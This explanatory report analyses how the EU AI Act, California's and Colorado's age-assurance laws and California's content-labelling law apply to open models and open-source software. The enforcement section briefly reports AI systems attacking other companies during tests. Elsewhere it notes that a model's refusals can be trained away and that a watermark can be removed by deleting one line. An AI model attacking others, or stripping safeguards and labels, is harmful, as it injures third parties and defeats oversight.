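Recital 103 denies the exemption to developers who make money from the model itself, and the European Commission interprets this broadly. A developer doesn't qualify if it lets academics use the model free but charges businesses, requires users to buy support, or offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or runs paid advertising there. A developer can keep the exemption if it gives away its weights and sells optional technical support, extra tools or a premium version. By the same reasoning, a laboratory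 that posts its weights for download and also charges for running the model on its own servers should keep the exemption, because users can avoid the charge by running the model themselves.

The Commission also treats personal data as payment if a developer collects it as a condition of access, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure and brings no commercial gain. This affects "gated" models, whose developers ask for contact details before allowing a download. Developers may check users' identities for safety if the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A developer that also added these users to a marketing list would probably lose the exemption.

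### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The Act gives no open-source exemption to developers of systemic-risk models, and it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Under Recital 104, a model's transparency and open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse its developer from the duties that apply to systemic-risk models. Published weights can partly replace a technical description, but not a risk assessment or a plan for handling incidents.

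The total counted toward the threshold includes computing used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer later threw away. It excludes computing used to train a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer distilled into the new one. An open model distilled from a much larger one can therefore remain below the threshold.

A developer that crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting it or learning that it will. Developers allocate computing in advance, so they may learn this before training begins. With the notification, the developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model's capabilities don't match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's size, architecture and training methods.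 The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't help the argument, because the Commission considers them a way of managing systemic risk rather than evidence that the risk is absent.

The rebuttal may become easier for a model trained with a given amount of computation as other models improve. The Commission says that "most advanced" doesn't refer to a fixed level, and that it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. An open model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations was near the frontier in 2024 and could be well behind it now. But better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation, so the developer would still need the benchmark results. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the model loses its systemic-risk status when the developer learns of the decision, and the open-source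 exemption should then apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An open-source developer would lose the exemption as soon as it learned of the decision. It could ask for a reassessment after six months, but would need new reasons.

### Two models under the same licence

Suppose an American laboratory releases two language models in late 2026, one trained with 10^24 operations and the other with 3 × 10^25. Both are free of charge under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits use, modification and redistribution with attribution. The laboratory also publishes the weights and the required information about architecture and usage.

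| Duty | Model at 10^24 | Model at 3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | No | Yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | Yes |
| Evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

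For the larger model, the laboratory has the same duties as the developer of a closed model of the same size. If the Commission accepted a rebuttal, the laboratory would need to provide only the copyright policy and the training summary. Neither model reaches 10^26 operations, so the laboratory would have no duties for either model under the American frontier laws.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they placed them on the EU market before 2 August 2025. This deadline applies to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024.

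### When a modifier becomes the provider

The AI Act doesn't say how much someone must change a model before taking on the duties of its provider, the Act's term for the responsible developer. The European Commission's test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of this, the Commission treats someone as the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

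The rule distinguishes the graduate student from the well-funded company when each modifies a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, which is difficult under the American definitions. The threshold is a third of that figure, or about 6.7 × 10^25. The student uses only 1.2 × 10^21 operations and has no provider duties. The company uses 9 × 10^25, or 45% of the original, so it becomes the provider. Because the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the company's version does too, and the company must notify the Commission.

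For someone who continues to train all of a model's weights, the rule limits how much data they can add before becoming its provider. Training a model with 20 billion active parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 operations. A modifier would reach the limit for that model by training it on about 2.8 trillion more tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

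A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. A developer that keeps its figures private can therefore leave people who modify its model with provider duties they would otherwise avoid. For example, a company might spend 5 × 10^24 operations modifying an open model that took 3 × 10^25 to train. If the company knows the original figure, its limit is 10^25 and it has no provider duties. If it can't estimate the figure, the limit drops to 3.3 × 10^24 and the company becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model.

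Modifiers who count as providers have to document only what they changed, and their copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data they added. If the modified model has no systemic risk and they publish it under an open licence, they could presumably claim the open-source exemption themselves.

The rule's weakness is that some dangerous changes need very little computing. Someone could train a systemic-risk model to stop refusing harmful requests using far less than a third of the original training compute. The Commission could still argue that this significantly changes the model's systemic risk, but its own indicator would count against that argument. There also seems to be a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. If someone adds 2 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25, but the modifier has used less than a third of the original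 amount.

### Claiming openness to avoid duties

Critics worry that firms will call their models open source to escape regulation, a practice known as open-washing. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, made this criticism in 2024 after surveying more than 45 generative AI systems. They found that many supposedly open models were open-weight at best, and warned against judging openness by a single feature such as the licence. Under such a test, a firm could publish its weights, keep its training data secret and still claim the legal benefits of openness.

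The European Commission's guidelines address much of the complaint about licences and payment. A firm can't get the exemption with a research-only licence, a cap on users or a free version reserved for academics. The guidelines do less about secrecy, since an exempt firm must summarise its training content but can keep the data and code private and need not publish its safety evaluations. The firm decides for itself whether it qualifies, because the Act doesn't require approval in advance. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

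A firm would gain less from falsely claiming openness than the criticism suggests. The claim can't exempt it from the systemic-risk duties, which are the most expensive, and a firm with business customers would probably write much of the omitted documentation for them anyway. The exemption from appointing a representative may matter more, because if a foreign developer wrongly claims it, European authorities may have nobody inside the EU to contact about the model.

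### References to the Act on Hugging Face

Some developers may rely on the exemption without meeting its conditions. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) examined how people refer to the Act on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. It covered the public projects created up to 2 September 2026: about 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million applications. It searched the projects' descriptions (called cards), discussion threads and commits (recorded changes) for the Act's name, abbreviation or number.

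The search produced 3,332 matches. Two researchers classified each one independently, agreed on 96% of them, and settled the rest by discussion. They discarded more than half, mostly because "AIA" meant something else, such as the language code for Arosi.

| Source | Number searched | Mentions of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | About 4.2 million | 1,394 |
| Discussions | About 1.1 million | 41 |
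| Commits | More than 70 million | 132 |

Only 0.033% of the cards mentioned the Act. Of those 1,394 cards, about 1,130 made a statement about compliance or who was responsible for it, often in a sentence or two and without explaining how the project complied. Nine said that the Act, or part of it, didn't apply. One of these treated 10^23 operations as a threshold in the Act itself, although the figure comes from the Commission's guidelines. People alleged violations in 15 discussions, ten of them started by one user. The Act seems to have affected which models were available in at least one case, because the owner of the image models Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said it retired them partly to prepare for the Act's requirements.

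Mojica-Hanke and colleagues call for immediate action to close a large gap in documentation, but their figures don't measure how many developers have failed to publish documents the Act requires. Many projects on the site are probably too small or too lightly modified to have duties as general-purpose models. A developer could also publish a copyright policy and a training summary without naming the Act, and the search would miss both. The study covered only English text and left out gated projects.

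They suspect that some developers say nothing because they assume the open-source exemption covers them. They didn't test this directly, but cite earlier research in which only 37.8% of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form. A model uploaded without a licence doesn't qualify for the exemption, because the developer hasn't granted the rights to use, modify and redistribute it.

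### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the requests to 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August.

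Some of these requests concerned the two duties that still apply to open models. According to Mondaq, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed training summaries and hadn't taken part in informal talks about compliance. It told them to provide the summaries and explain how they followed copyright law. Other requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Arab 48 instead reports that the 30-plus companies' replies concerned safety and security, and that the recipients included Chinese firms. Several Chinese laboratories publish open-weight models, so some of them may have received requests, but the Commission didn't name the companies. The requests don't establish that anyone broke the law.

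The recipients named since then are best known for closed models. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their systems attacked other companies during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reported this questioning in late November.

An open-model developer that ignores a request risks a fine, and in serious cases the AI Office can restrict the model's availability in the EU. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a complaints channel through which companies that build on a model can prompt an inquiry. A company using an exempt open model would have grounds to complain about a missing copyright policy or training summary, but not about missing technical documentation.

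## Where do operating systems stand, and which laws exempt them?

The frontier AI laws don't regulate operating systems, so they have no exemption for them. The American laws impose duties on whoever trained a sufficiently large foundation model, and the EU AI Act imposes its duties for general-purpose models on the model's provider. The well-known exemptions for Linux come from California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which the legislature amended in 2026, and from a similar act in Colorado. Both are age-assurance laws, which govern how apps find out whether a user is a child. Neither deals with catastrophic risk from AI, and an exemption from either doesn't change a developer's duties under the frontier laws.

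### Operating systems and the models inside them

An operating system runs other programs and manages a computer's memory, files and hardware. Programmers write its source code rather than training it on a broad data set, so it isn't a foundation model, no matter how much computing power they use to build and test it. They also aren't responsible for the models other people train on it. If a laboratory trains a frontier model on thousands of machines running Linux, it is the frontier developer, and the volunteers who maintain Linux have no duties under these laws.

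If a vendor trains its own model and ships it inside an operating system, any duties it has come from the model. Suppose a phone company trains a model with 3 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens and builds it into its operating system to summarise messages. The training takes about 1.8 × 10^23 operations, less than 1/500 of the American threshold, so the company has no frontier duties. But the model exceeds the European Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, so in the EU the company would need a copyright policy and a training summary, as well as technical documentation unless the model qualified for the open-source exemption. It would need the same documents if it sold the model separately.

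The phone might send harder requests to a second model on the company's servers. If the company trained that model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer under the American laws. It would have to publish a transparency report on the model, even if users could reach the model only through the operating system. If the company instead paid an AI laboratory for access to the laboratory's model, the laboratory would have these duties. For the same reason, a Linux distribution that packages another group's open-weight model without training it further would not have them.

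An assistant built into an operating system can also count as an AI system under the EU AI Act. Its supplier then has the same disclosure duty as the maker of any other chatbot.

### Why age laws come up in debates about AI

Age-assurance laws and AI safety rules can create the same problem for open projects. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) argues that many bills assume one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens to it afterwards. His essay begins with open-weight AI and uses California's age law as a case study.

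Governor Newsom signed measures on the oversight of AI companies one day before he signed a package on children's online safety, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). The package contained the operating-system exemption and a separate law on companion chatbots for children. Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws* (2026) reports that the chatbot law will require yearly risk assessments and independent child-safety audits from 2029. The operating-system exemption applies only to the age-signal law, so it wouldn't exempt an open-source chatbot from those audits.

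The laws also define "developer" differently. In SB 53 it means someone who trains an AI model, while in the age law it means someone who owns an app or controls its hosting in an app store. A company could be both, and would then have to comply with each law separately.

### How California's age signal works

The Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) is meant to save families from proving a child's age to every app. According to *AB 1856* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later amendment, a child can easily enter a false birth date, identity documents create privacy risks, and software that estimates age from behaviour or a face performs badly near the ages that matter most. California instead has an adult enter the child's age once, while setting up the device. It accepts the adult's word, whereas Texas and Utah require "commercially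 reasonable" checks such as government ID, according to Tom's Hardware's *California introduces age verification law for all operating systems*.

Suppose a parent sets up a laptop for a 14-year-old and enters the child's birth date. The operating system converts the date into one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When the child downloads and opens a video app, the app's developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store. The operating system sends the bracket through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for programs to exchange data, and should send no more information than the law requires.

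The law then treats the developer as knowing that the user is between 13 and 15, even if the developer ignores the signal. This prevents the developer from claiming ignorance under other laws that protect children. If the developer has clear and convincing information that the user is 11, it must rely on that information instead. The developer may not share the signal with anyone else for purposes the act doesn't require.

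A negligent violation carries a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per affected child, and an intentional one up to $7,500. Only California's Attorney General can sue. An operating system with 2,000 affected children in the state could cost its provider up to $5 million for one negligent violation, or $15 million for an intentional one. Providers that try in good faith to comply aren't liable for an incorrect signal, but this protection doesn't seem to cover a provider that never builds the age interface.

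### Why the law fitted Linux badly

AB 1043 covered anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" the operating system on a general-purpose computer. Apple does all three for the iPhone. For a Linux distribution, the description could fit the volunteers who write the kernel, the project that assembles the distribution, and a company that sells a modified copy. The act didn't specify which of them should build the age interface. Slater adds that the act appeared to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code to an operating system or app.

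Many distributions also have no central accounts. Someone installing Debian downloads a file, often from a server that a university or another volunteer runs, and chooses a username and password that stay on the computer. Debian doesn't learn the person's name or age, or even that the installation took place. Because it couldn't count its users in California or the children among them, neither the project nor the state could easily work out the possible penalty.

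A distribution without central accounts could still provide an age signal. Its installer could ask for a birth date and save it on the computer, where a small local program would answer requests from apps. But anyone with full control of the computer could change the date or delete the program, and another group could publish a fork without it. The distribution's developers would also have to maintain the interface and persuade thousands of independent app developers to use it. Tom's Hardware thought small projects were more likely to add a notice that their software wasn't intended for use in California.

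### How the exemption got into AB 1856

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 1043, introduced the amending bill, AB 1856, in February 2026. By April it included a partial solution that would require a provider to ask for an age only if its operating system had an account setup feature. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, this would exempt systems that do not or cannot offer such a feature. That would help an operating system on a simple display with no user accounts, but Debian could still have been covered, because its installer normally creates a local account and the bill didn't define "account setup feature".

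The licence-based exemption came later. Tom's Hardware's *California moves to exempt Linux from its upcoming age-verification law* (2026) reports it in the version dated 18 May, after open-source developers and digital-rights groups complained about the original act. A later article from the same outlet dates the exemption to February, but the April text still defined operating system providers with no exception for open licences.

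The exemption narrowed the law, but other parts of the bill would have widened it. EFF, a digital-rights group, welcomed the exemption but objected that the May version would make every browser and website request and collect users' ages. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), drops the separate duties for browser providers and website operators and prohibits anyone from requesting an age signal unless a law requires it.

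### California's wording beside Colorado's

California's definition of an operating system provider excludes anyone who offers an operating system or app under a licence that lets people "copy, redistribute, and modify the software". The GPL, MIT, BSD and Apache licences, which cover much of the world's open-source software, all meet this test, according to *California lawmakers unanimously pass Linux exemption from age-verification law* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

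The clause doesn't contain the words "open source", and its test is easier to meet than the usual definition of that term. It doesn't mention the freedom to use software for any purpose or require the distributor to supply the source code. A licence that allowed copying, redistribution and modification only for non-commercial purposes might therefore qualify, but it would not meet the conditions of the EU AI Act's exemption for general-purpose models.

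The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-051* (2026) uses the same three permissions but also requires that recipients be able to exercise them "without any platform-imposed technical or contractual restrictions" on installing modified versions. Free-software developers have argued about such restrictions since the 2000s, when TiVo sold digital video recorders that ran Linux but wouldn't start a modified copy of it, even though owners had a legal right to change the software.

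| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 10 September 2026 | 3 June 2026 |
| Duties begin | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| Deadline for devices already set up | Before 1 July 2027 | Before 1 January 2029 |
| Licence test | Copy, redistribute and modify | The same, with no restrictions on installing modified versions |
| Who the exemption names | Operating system providers | Operating system providers and app developers |
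| Systems that must ask for an age | Those with an account setup feature | Those whose provider runs or preinstalls a commercial app store |
| Devices | Any general-purpose computing device | Devices intended for consumers |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 or $7,500 per affected child | $2,500 or $7,500 per minor harmed |

Colorado's act would leave out most Linux distributions even without the licence exemption. It defines an account as a link between an operating system and a covered app store, so a username stored only on a laptop doesn't count. An app store is covered only if it distributes apps on a commercial basis, and the act excludes code repositories. A volunteer-run distribution with a free software catalogue would therefore have no duty to ask for anyone's age.

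California's definition of an app store covers any public website or platform, commercial or not, that helps people download apps from third-party developers. This could include a Linux distribution's software catalogue. Tom's Hardware points out that this should make little practical difference on an exempt system. The store's main duty is to request a signal from the operating system provider and pass it on, but an exempt system doesn't produce one. The amendment also excludes software components that stores don't offer to consumers as separate apps, so the maintainer of a code library inside a photo editor has no duty to ask for a user's age.

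The two states may treat the photo editor itself differently. Colorado's clause exempts developers who distribute an app under a qualifying licence. California's clause excludes them only from the definition of an operating system provider, and leaves the definition of a developer unchanged. If volunteers publish the editor in Microsoft's app store, California may still require them to request an age signal from Windows, even though the licence would qualify them for Colorado's exemption.

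### Debian, SteamOS and locked phones

The clearest cases are Debian and the version of Android on most Android phones. SteamOS, Valve's Linux-based system for its handheld game console, is harder to classify. The table also includes a hypothetical phone with entirely open-source software, because the two states' tests give different results for it.

| Operating system | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
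| Debian | Exempt | Exempt |
| SteamOS | Unclear | Unclear |
| Android as usually sold, on a locked phone | Covered | Covered |
| Fully open-source Android, on a locked phone with a commercial app store | Probably exempt | Covered |
| Windows, from a company that also publishes open-source apps | Probably covered | Probably covered |

Debian's licences allow people to copy, redistribute and modify almost everything in the system, and the project doesn't stop anyone from installing an altered version. But since 2023 its official installer has included some proprietary firmware, the low-level software that parts such as wireless cards need to work. Under a very strict reading, Debian wouldn't qualify for the exemption because users can't modify every file, but neither would many of the other distributions that legislators were trying to protect.

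SteamOS raises the same issue on a larger scale. It combines open-source components from Arch Linux with the proprietary Steam client, which people use to buy and run games. If "the software" means only the underlying operating system, Valve has a good argument for exemption in both states. If it also includes everything Valve distributes with it, the Steam client would fail the licence test. Tom's Hardware considers the answer unclear in California.

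Colorado's extra condition wouldn't settle the question. Valve lets owners of its console install other operating systems, but that doesn't give them permission to modify the Steam client. If Colorado looked at the whole package, Valve would have to ask for users' ages because it preinstalls a commercial app store. In California, Valve could avoid the duties of an operating system provider but still have to request age signals as a store when people run Steam on Windows.

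Google publishes much of Android's code under open-source licences, but most phones also come with proprietary Google apps. Many manufacturers lock the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, so the phone runs only versions they approve. Tom's Hardware treats this commercial form of Android as fully covered in California. It considers GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused system built from Android's open code, exempt there because its licences pass the test, although Brazil's child-safety law still applies to it.

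Suppose the invented phone's manufacturer removes every proprietary component but still locks the bootloader. The manufacturer passes California's test because the licence lets the owner copy, redistribute and modify the software. It fails Colorado's test, and so can't claim the exemption there, because the lock is a technical restriction on installing modified versions.

Phones will be harder to classify if the manufacturer makes owners wait a week to unlock the bootloader, or accepts only modified versions signed by a known developer. Colorado's reference to restrictions on "installing all modified versions" could cover a restriction that affects any modified version, or only one that blocks them all. The first reading fits the exemption's purpose better, because under the second a manufacturer could qualify by approving a single harmless variation.

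### Companies with open and closed products

Microsoft sells Windows under a proprietary licence but also publishes PowerShell, a command-line program, under the MIT licence. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) argues that such a company could try to use California's exemption for all its operating systems. The clause excludes a person or entity that distributes "an operating system or application" under a qualifying licence from being an operating system provider. Because Microsoft distributes PowerShell, a literal reading would exclude it even when it distributes Windows.

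The word "application" somewhat supports this argument. Someone who distributes only an app isn't an operating system provider anyway, so the word is redundant if the exemption applies separately to each product. It has a function in Colorado's clause, which also exempts app developers. California's legislators may have wanted to protect open-source apps in a similar way and put the protection in the wrong definition.

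A court would still have good reasons to reject the broad reading. Apple and Google publish open-source software too, so that reading would exempt the companies behind most consumer phones and computers. Legislators would have had little reason to amend the rules for operating system providers in such detail while exempting nearly all of them. The phrase "the software" also suggests that the licence must cover the product for which the company claims the exemption.

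Colorado's added condition doesn't solve the problem, because its clause also exempts a provider that distributes "an operating system or application" on the required terms. PowerShell meets those terms, and people can install modified versions of it. Either state could fix this by limiting the exemption to duties that concern the openly licensed product, much as New York's frontier law limits its university exemption to academic research.

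### Official interpretation and start dates

As of 1 September 2026, neither a California court nor the state's Attorney General had settled whether the broad reading was correct, according to Novaknown. Newsom signed AB 1856 nine days later, and the law's duties don't begin until January 2027. The Attorney General's view will matter most at first, because nobody else can sue under the act. A formal opinion could help companies plan, but courts would ultimately decide what the exemption means.

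The Senate passed the final version of the bill 39–0, and the Assembly accepted it 69–0. Colorado's bill was more contested. It passed a House committee by one vote, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Age Attestation on Computing Devices* (2026). The act provided for a public vote in November 2026 if opponents filed a referendum petition within 90 days of the end of the legislative session.

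California amended its act before the original duties took effect, so Debian and similar projects never had to build an age interface. If Valve relies on California's exemption and the Attorney General disagrees that it qualifies, it could face penalties for devices set up from 1 January 2027. Colorado's duties start 18 months later, so Valve has more time to resolve its position there.

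## What do California's content-labelling rules ask of open models and the sites that host them?

The California AI Transparency Act makes developers of AI systems that generate images, video or audio put hidden labels in that content and offer a free tool to detect them. Unlike SB 53, it concerns what a model produces rather than how dangerous the model is, and it has no compute threshold, so it can cover an image model that a hobbyist trained on one graphics card. Like the EU's rule on marking AI-generated content, it doesn't exempt open-source systems.

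California has amended its content-labelling law twice since passing it as SB 942 in 2024. AB 853, signed in October 2025, moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for sites that host AI models. SB 1000, in force since 30 September 2026, extended the law to developers of any size and dropped a requirement that standard open-source licences couldn't meet. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would not affect these rules because it would block only state laws on catastrophic risk.

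### Labels and detection tools

The rules that took effect on 2 August applied to "covered providers", meaning anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), these providers had to:

- put a latent disclosure, a label that software can read but people don't notice, in every image, video or recording their system created;
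- give users the option of adding a visible label;
- offer a free public tool that checks whether content came from their system, and that accepts uploads, web links and requests from other programs.

The latent disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. Providers face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so 30 days without labels could cost $150,000. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, but private individuals can't.

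The act's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, but its labelling duties don't cover text (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). The developer of an open language model therefore has nothing to label unless the model also produces images, video or sound.

Developers usually label an image with metadata or a watermark. Metadata is a record stored in the image file, and a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A watermark is a pattern of tiny pixel changes that software can detect. With open models, separate code often adds the label after the model has made the image. The code published with Stable Diffusion in 2022 added an invisible watermark this way, and users could turn it off by deleting one line.

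A developer can instead train the model to watermark its images, which makes the watermark harder to turn off, though further training can remove it. Such a watermark is normally the same in every image, so it can't record when someone made a particular one. Recording the time requires code that runs whenever the model generates an image, and a developer who publishes only weights doesn't supply that code.

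### The duty to revoke a licence

SB 942 also required providers to make their licensees agree by contract to keep the system able to add latent disclosures. If a provider knew that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. GitHub and its allies asked lawmakers to change these rules.

The contract requirement conflicts with open-source licences even if no one removes a label. Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence let people modify any part of the software, including the part that adds labels. A provider could write a licence that protected the labelling code, but it would no longer be open-source in the usual sense.

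Revoking a licence is even harder. Apache 2.0's copyright licence is expressly irrevocable. The MIT licence isn't, but it gives the licensor no express right to cancel. The GPL ends automatically for anyone who breaks its terms, but deleting a watermark doesn't break them. A provider using one of these licences could change the terms for its next release, but people could keep using the current version under the old terms.

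Even a provider with the right to revoke a licence often wouldn't know whom to contact, because people can download weights without giving their names, get them from another site or copy them from a friend. Someone who has the weights can also delete the labelling code and run the model offline, whether or not they still have a licence.

### What the provider knows and what is feasible

The law's use of the word "knows" resolves much of the complaint about unknown recipients, because a provider had to revoke a licence only if it knew what the licensee had done. It had no duty to revoke the licence of someone who quietly removed the labels at home, but it would have had one if someone published a copy advertised as label-free and another user reported it to the provider. The contract requirement didn't depend on knowledge, however, so a provider that released its system under Apache 2.0 arguably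 broke the law as soon as it did so.

Some people also make a weaker argument, that open weights can never comply because users can always remove the labelling step. SB 942 required labels to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove "to the extent it is technically feasible", but this referred to removal from the image, video or recording. A watermark that survives cropping and compression could meet the test even if the user could have turned it off before making the image. SB 942 dealt with changes to the system separately, in its licensing rules, which would have had little purpose if every system that users could alter already broke the law.

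The feasibility clause didn't apply to the licensing rules, so a provider couldn't excuse itself by showing that its licence made revocation impossible. The objection was therefore right about contracts and revocation, at least for providers with more than a million users. Most open projects had far fewer, but a popular model could pass a million without its developer knowing, because nobody counts the people who run copies on their own computers.

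### How SB 1000 changed the act

State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942, introduced SB 1000 to update the act for newer labelling technology. He argued that some labels can't yet survive file compression or deliberate attacks, and that visible labels might lead people to assume that unlabelled content is real. The bill therefore dropped the visible label and required hidden ones to work with widely adopted standards.

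The bill also removed the million-user threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of the June version, listed this among the bill's "minor adjustments" and recorded no opposition. For open-source developers the change was major, because it extended the act's duties to thousands of people who had never had any. Becker's statement in the analysis doesn't explain why he wanted it. But the committee noted that people had used open-source models to build cheap apps that make fake nude images of real people, and a small app like this could have stayed below the old threshold.

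The August text of SB 1000 eased the licensing rules without removing the conflict. Providers would have had to act only against "identifiable" licensees, with no duty to monitor anyone. But they would still have had to write compliance into the licence and revoke a violator's licence, now within 72 hours. Legislators replaced these rules with a system of notices before passing the bill. Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it took effect that day, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026).

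| | Act as of 2 August 2026 | SB 1000, August text | SB 1000 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | More than a million monthly visitors or users | Any size | Any size |
| Detection tool | Free tool from the provider | Provider's or a third party's | Provider's or a third party's |
| Visible label | Provider must offer it | No duty | No duty |
| Terms for licensees | Contract must require them to keep labelling | Licence must require compliance and allow termination | Provider must tell them their duties |
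| Provider knows a licensee has disabled labelling | Revoke within 96 hours | Terminate within 72 hours if the licensee is identifiable | Terminate or send notice within 72 hours if the licensee is identifiable |
| Licensee's response | Stop using the system after revocation | Stop using or sharing it, including copies | Fix it or stop within 96 hours of notice, and report back |
| Monitoring of licensees | Not mentioned | Not required | Not required |

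A provider can send a notice instead of terminating a licence, which resolves most of the conflict with open licences, such as Apache, that it can't cancel. The provider must also tell licensees about their duties when it licenses the system, and could presumably do so in a file distributed with the weights, without changing the licence. If a licensee doesn't report back, or reports that it has neither fixed the system nor stopped using it, the provider must inform the Attorney General, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

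A licensee who ignores the notice may still have the copyright holder's permission, but that permission doesn't excuse anyone from obeying a statute. The enacted version relies on this distinction by directly requiring the licensee to restore the labels or stop, whereas SB 942 required the provider to withdraw rights that it might have given away permanently.

SB 1000 leaves some uncertainty about when labelling is feasible. The duty to label now applies only to the extent technically feasible, but the label must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with. A developer could argue that no available watermark meets this standard for its model. The bill's findings, as quoted in TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* while the bill was pending, support that argument because they describe AI provenance technology as "still developing". They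 would be less help to a developer that had made no attempt to label anything.

Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029. This could help an open project that builds synthetic voices for people who have lost their speech. A general-purpose voice model probably wouldn't qualify just because some of its users are disabled. A provider that falsely claims the exemption faces a penalty of $50,000.

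### What hosting platforms must do from January 2027

From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform may not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that doesn't add the disclosures the act requires. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) defines a hosting platform as a website or app that offers the source code or weights of such a system for download. This definition covers Hugging Face and GitHub, and could cover a university's mirror or a project's own download page. AB 853 sets no minimum size for hosting platforms, but it covers social networks and search engines only if they have more than two million monthly users. The August text of SB 1000 left the hosting duty unchanged, and the enacted version appears to do the same.

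The definition leaves out a word and refers to making weights available for download "by a resident of the state". This most likely means that Californians can download the weights, but it could also mean that a Californian made them available, which would exclude most of the world's models.

SB 1000 greatly increases the number of models that the hosting duty could affect. Under the old threshold, a site could argue that it was free to keep hosting smaller projects that didn't label, because the act required labels only from providers with more than a million users. Now the act requires labels from almost every publicly accessible system that makes images, video or audio. AB 853 has no exception for models that were already online. Many older image models have no labelling code, and their developers may no longer maintain them.

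The word "knowingly" means that sites don't have to test every model they host, which would be unrealistic for Hugging Face with its millions of models. But a site might learn that a model adds no labels from a complaint, or from a model description that advertises the lack of a watermark. Under California's Penal Code, a person acts "knowingly" if they know the facts, even if they don't know that the conduct is illegal. If a court applied the same meaning here, a site that knew a model added no labels couldn't defend itself by saying it had misunderstood the act.

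A site that investigates its models could therefore take on more legal risk than one that doesn't. Some sites might avoid automatic checks and wait for complaints. Others might make developers promise that their models comply, or block downloads in California. AB 853 gives a site no set period to fix a problem after learning of it, so removing the model would often be safest. A site could keep a model if labelling wasn't technically feasible, because the act wouldn't require the labels, but the site would have to judge feasibility itself.

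The penalties for hosting platforms are probably lower than those for providers. AB 853 makes any violator liable for $5,000 per violation, but the clause that makes each day a separate violation doesn't mention hosting platforms. A site that knowingly hosted one unlabelled model for 30 days might owe only $5,000. A court could still treat every model, or even every download, as a separate violation.

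### A volunteer's fine-tune

Suppose a volunteer in Oregon fine-tunes an open image model on botanical drawings and posts the new weights on a public repository under Apache 2.0. About 400 people download them each month.

Under the wording in force in August, she wasn't a covered provider, because her model had far fewer than a million users. She might still have been a licensee of the company that made the original model. If that company had enough users to be covered and learned that her version couldn't add labels, it would have had to revoke her licence within 96 hours. If she carried on after that, the state could have asked a court to stop her and make her pay its legal fees. But if the company had also used Apache 2.0, it would have had no clear way to revoke her licence.

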